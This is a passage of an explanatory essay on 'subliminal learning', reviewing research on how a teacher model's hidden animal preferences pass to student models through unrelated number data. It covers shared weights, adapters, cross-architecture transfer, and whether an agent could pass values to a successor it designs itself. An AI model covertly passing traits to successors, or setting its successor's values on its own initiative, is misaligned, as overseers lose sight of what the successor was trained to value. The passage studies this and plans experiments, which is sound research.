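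Their explanation assumes that the teacher and the student start from the same weights. In a simplified version, the teacher's preference comes from a small change $\Delta$ to those weights, and a matrix $J$ describes how the model's answers to number prompts respond to small changes in weights. The teacher's answers then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. With a squared-error loss, one small training step of size $\eta$ changes the student's weights by $\eta J^\top J\Delta$. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

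$$\Delta^\top(\eta J^\top J\Delta) = \eta\,\|J\Delta\|^2 \geq 0$$

so the student never moves against the teacher's change, whatever the training text is about. This doesn't guarantee that any particular trait will pass to the student. The argument also fails if the models start from different weights, because the same change then means something different in each. Cloud and colleagues did not find the effect between independently initialised models.

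Later researchers disagreed about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute the effect to low-rank adapters (LoRA), because it disappeared when they trained all the weights. They also found that the effect depends on context. After training on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, one student model mentioned wolves in 50 per cent of its answers about favourite animals when the conversation began with the standard instructions used in training. Without those instructions, the figure was 13 per cent, compared with 9 per cent before training.

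Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, dispute the claim about adapters. A student trained on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher chose cats 87 per cent of the time when it used a rank-1 adapter, but 3 per cent of the time when all its weights were trained. With far more data, training all the weights could also pass on the preference. Penalising large changes to the weights also strengthened the effect in high-rank adapters. Such restrictions favour simple solutions, which Feng and colleagues suspect express the hidden preference more strongly. They also suspect that the best amount of restriction depends on how complex the teacher's trait is, though their experiments on this are preliminary.

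Shared starting weights help a student model pick up its teacher's preference, but they are not strictly necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used small open models from two families, Pythia and OLMo, and compared each student with control students trained on an unbiased model's numbers. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97 per cent of students preferred the target animal more strongly than any control did, and the median gain among those students was 35 percentage points. With the same starting weights but pretraining data in a different order, 47 per cent did, with a median gain of 6 points. When one model was a Pythia and the other an OLMo, only 14 per cent did, with a median gain of 2.5 points, though that is still far more students than chance would produce.

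### What a new architecture would inherit

An agent that designs a successor with a new architecture can't copy its own weights into it. These results suggest that the successor would also miss most of whatever passes through unrelated data, and would mainly learn what is visible in its predecessor's answers. This makes it harder to pass on values that the predecessor can't express in words or examples, but it also makes the successor less likely to inherit flaws that nobody has noticed.

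Some of the hidden signal may still pass to the student, depending on the training method. A student can learn from the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next word, instead of from finished text. Tang and colleagues found that a preference for bears passed this way in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, all with compatible vocabularies. When they removed animal names from the probabilities in a related test, almost nothing passed from a Pythia model to a larger one, so the signal between different models may consist largely of ordinary information about animals. Other researchers have passed preferences between model families through ordinary prose, after filtering out explicit references. According to Feng and colleagues, follow-up work found that this prose still contained traces of the preference, which people and language models can often identify.

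Most of these experiments concern very simple traits. Specifying one favourite from a thousand animals takes about ten bits, while specifying the assistant's sense of when to break a confidence probably takes many more. None of these experiments shows that a value with so many conditions can pass through unrelated data, even between identical models. The wolf experiment is a reason to doubt that it can, since a simple preference that passed to the student mostly disappeared when the opening instructions changed.

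### What models already write

Models already produce much of the material that shapes later models. Feng and colleagues note that models write training data, filter pretraining text, label preferences and judge outputs. Some also help write principles, as Claude models did for Anthropic's constitution.

In these cases, people chose the overall aim and decided how to use what the models wrote. There is no well-documented case of a model replacing its own learned dispositions with an explicit goal, or deciding on its own initiative what its successor should value. Omohundro's prediction about self-improving systems is therefore still untested.

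Researchers could measure the loss without waiting for such a system. They could train an assistant on rated conversations, ask it to write a specification of its values, and then train two new models, one on the specification and the other on a set of the assistant's verdicts of the same size in bits. Comparing both models with the original assistant on unfamiliar cases involving confidences would show how much each method loses. Repeating the process for ten generations would show whether the losses keep growing, and using a different architecture each time would show how much the successors depended on shared weights.
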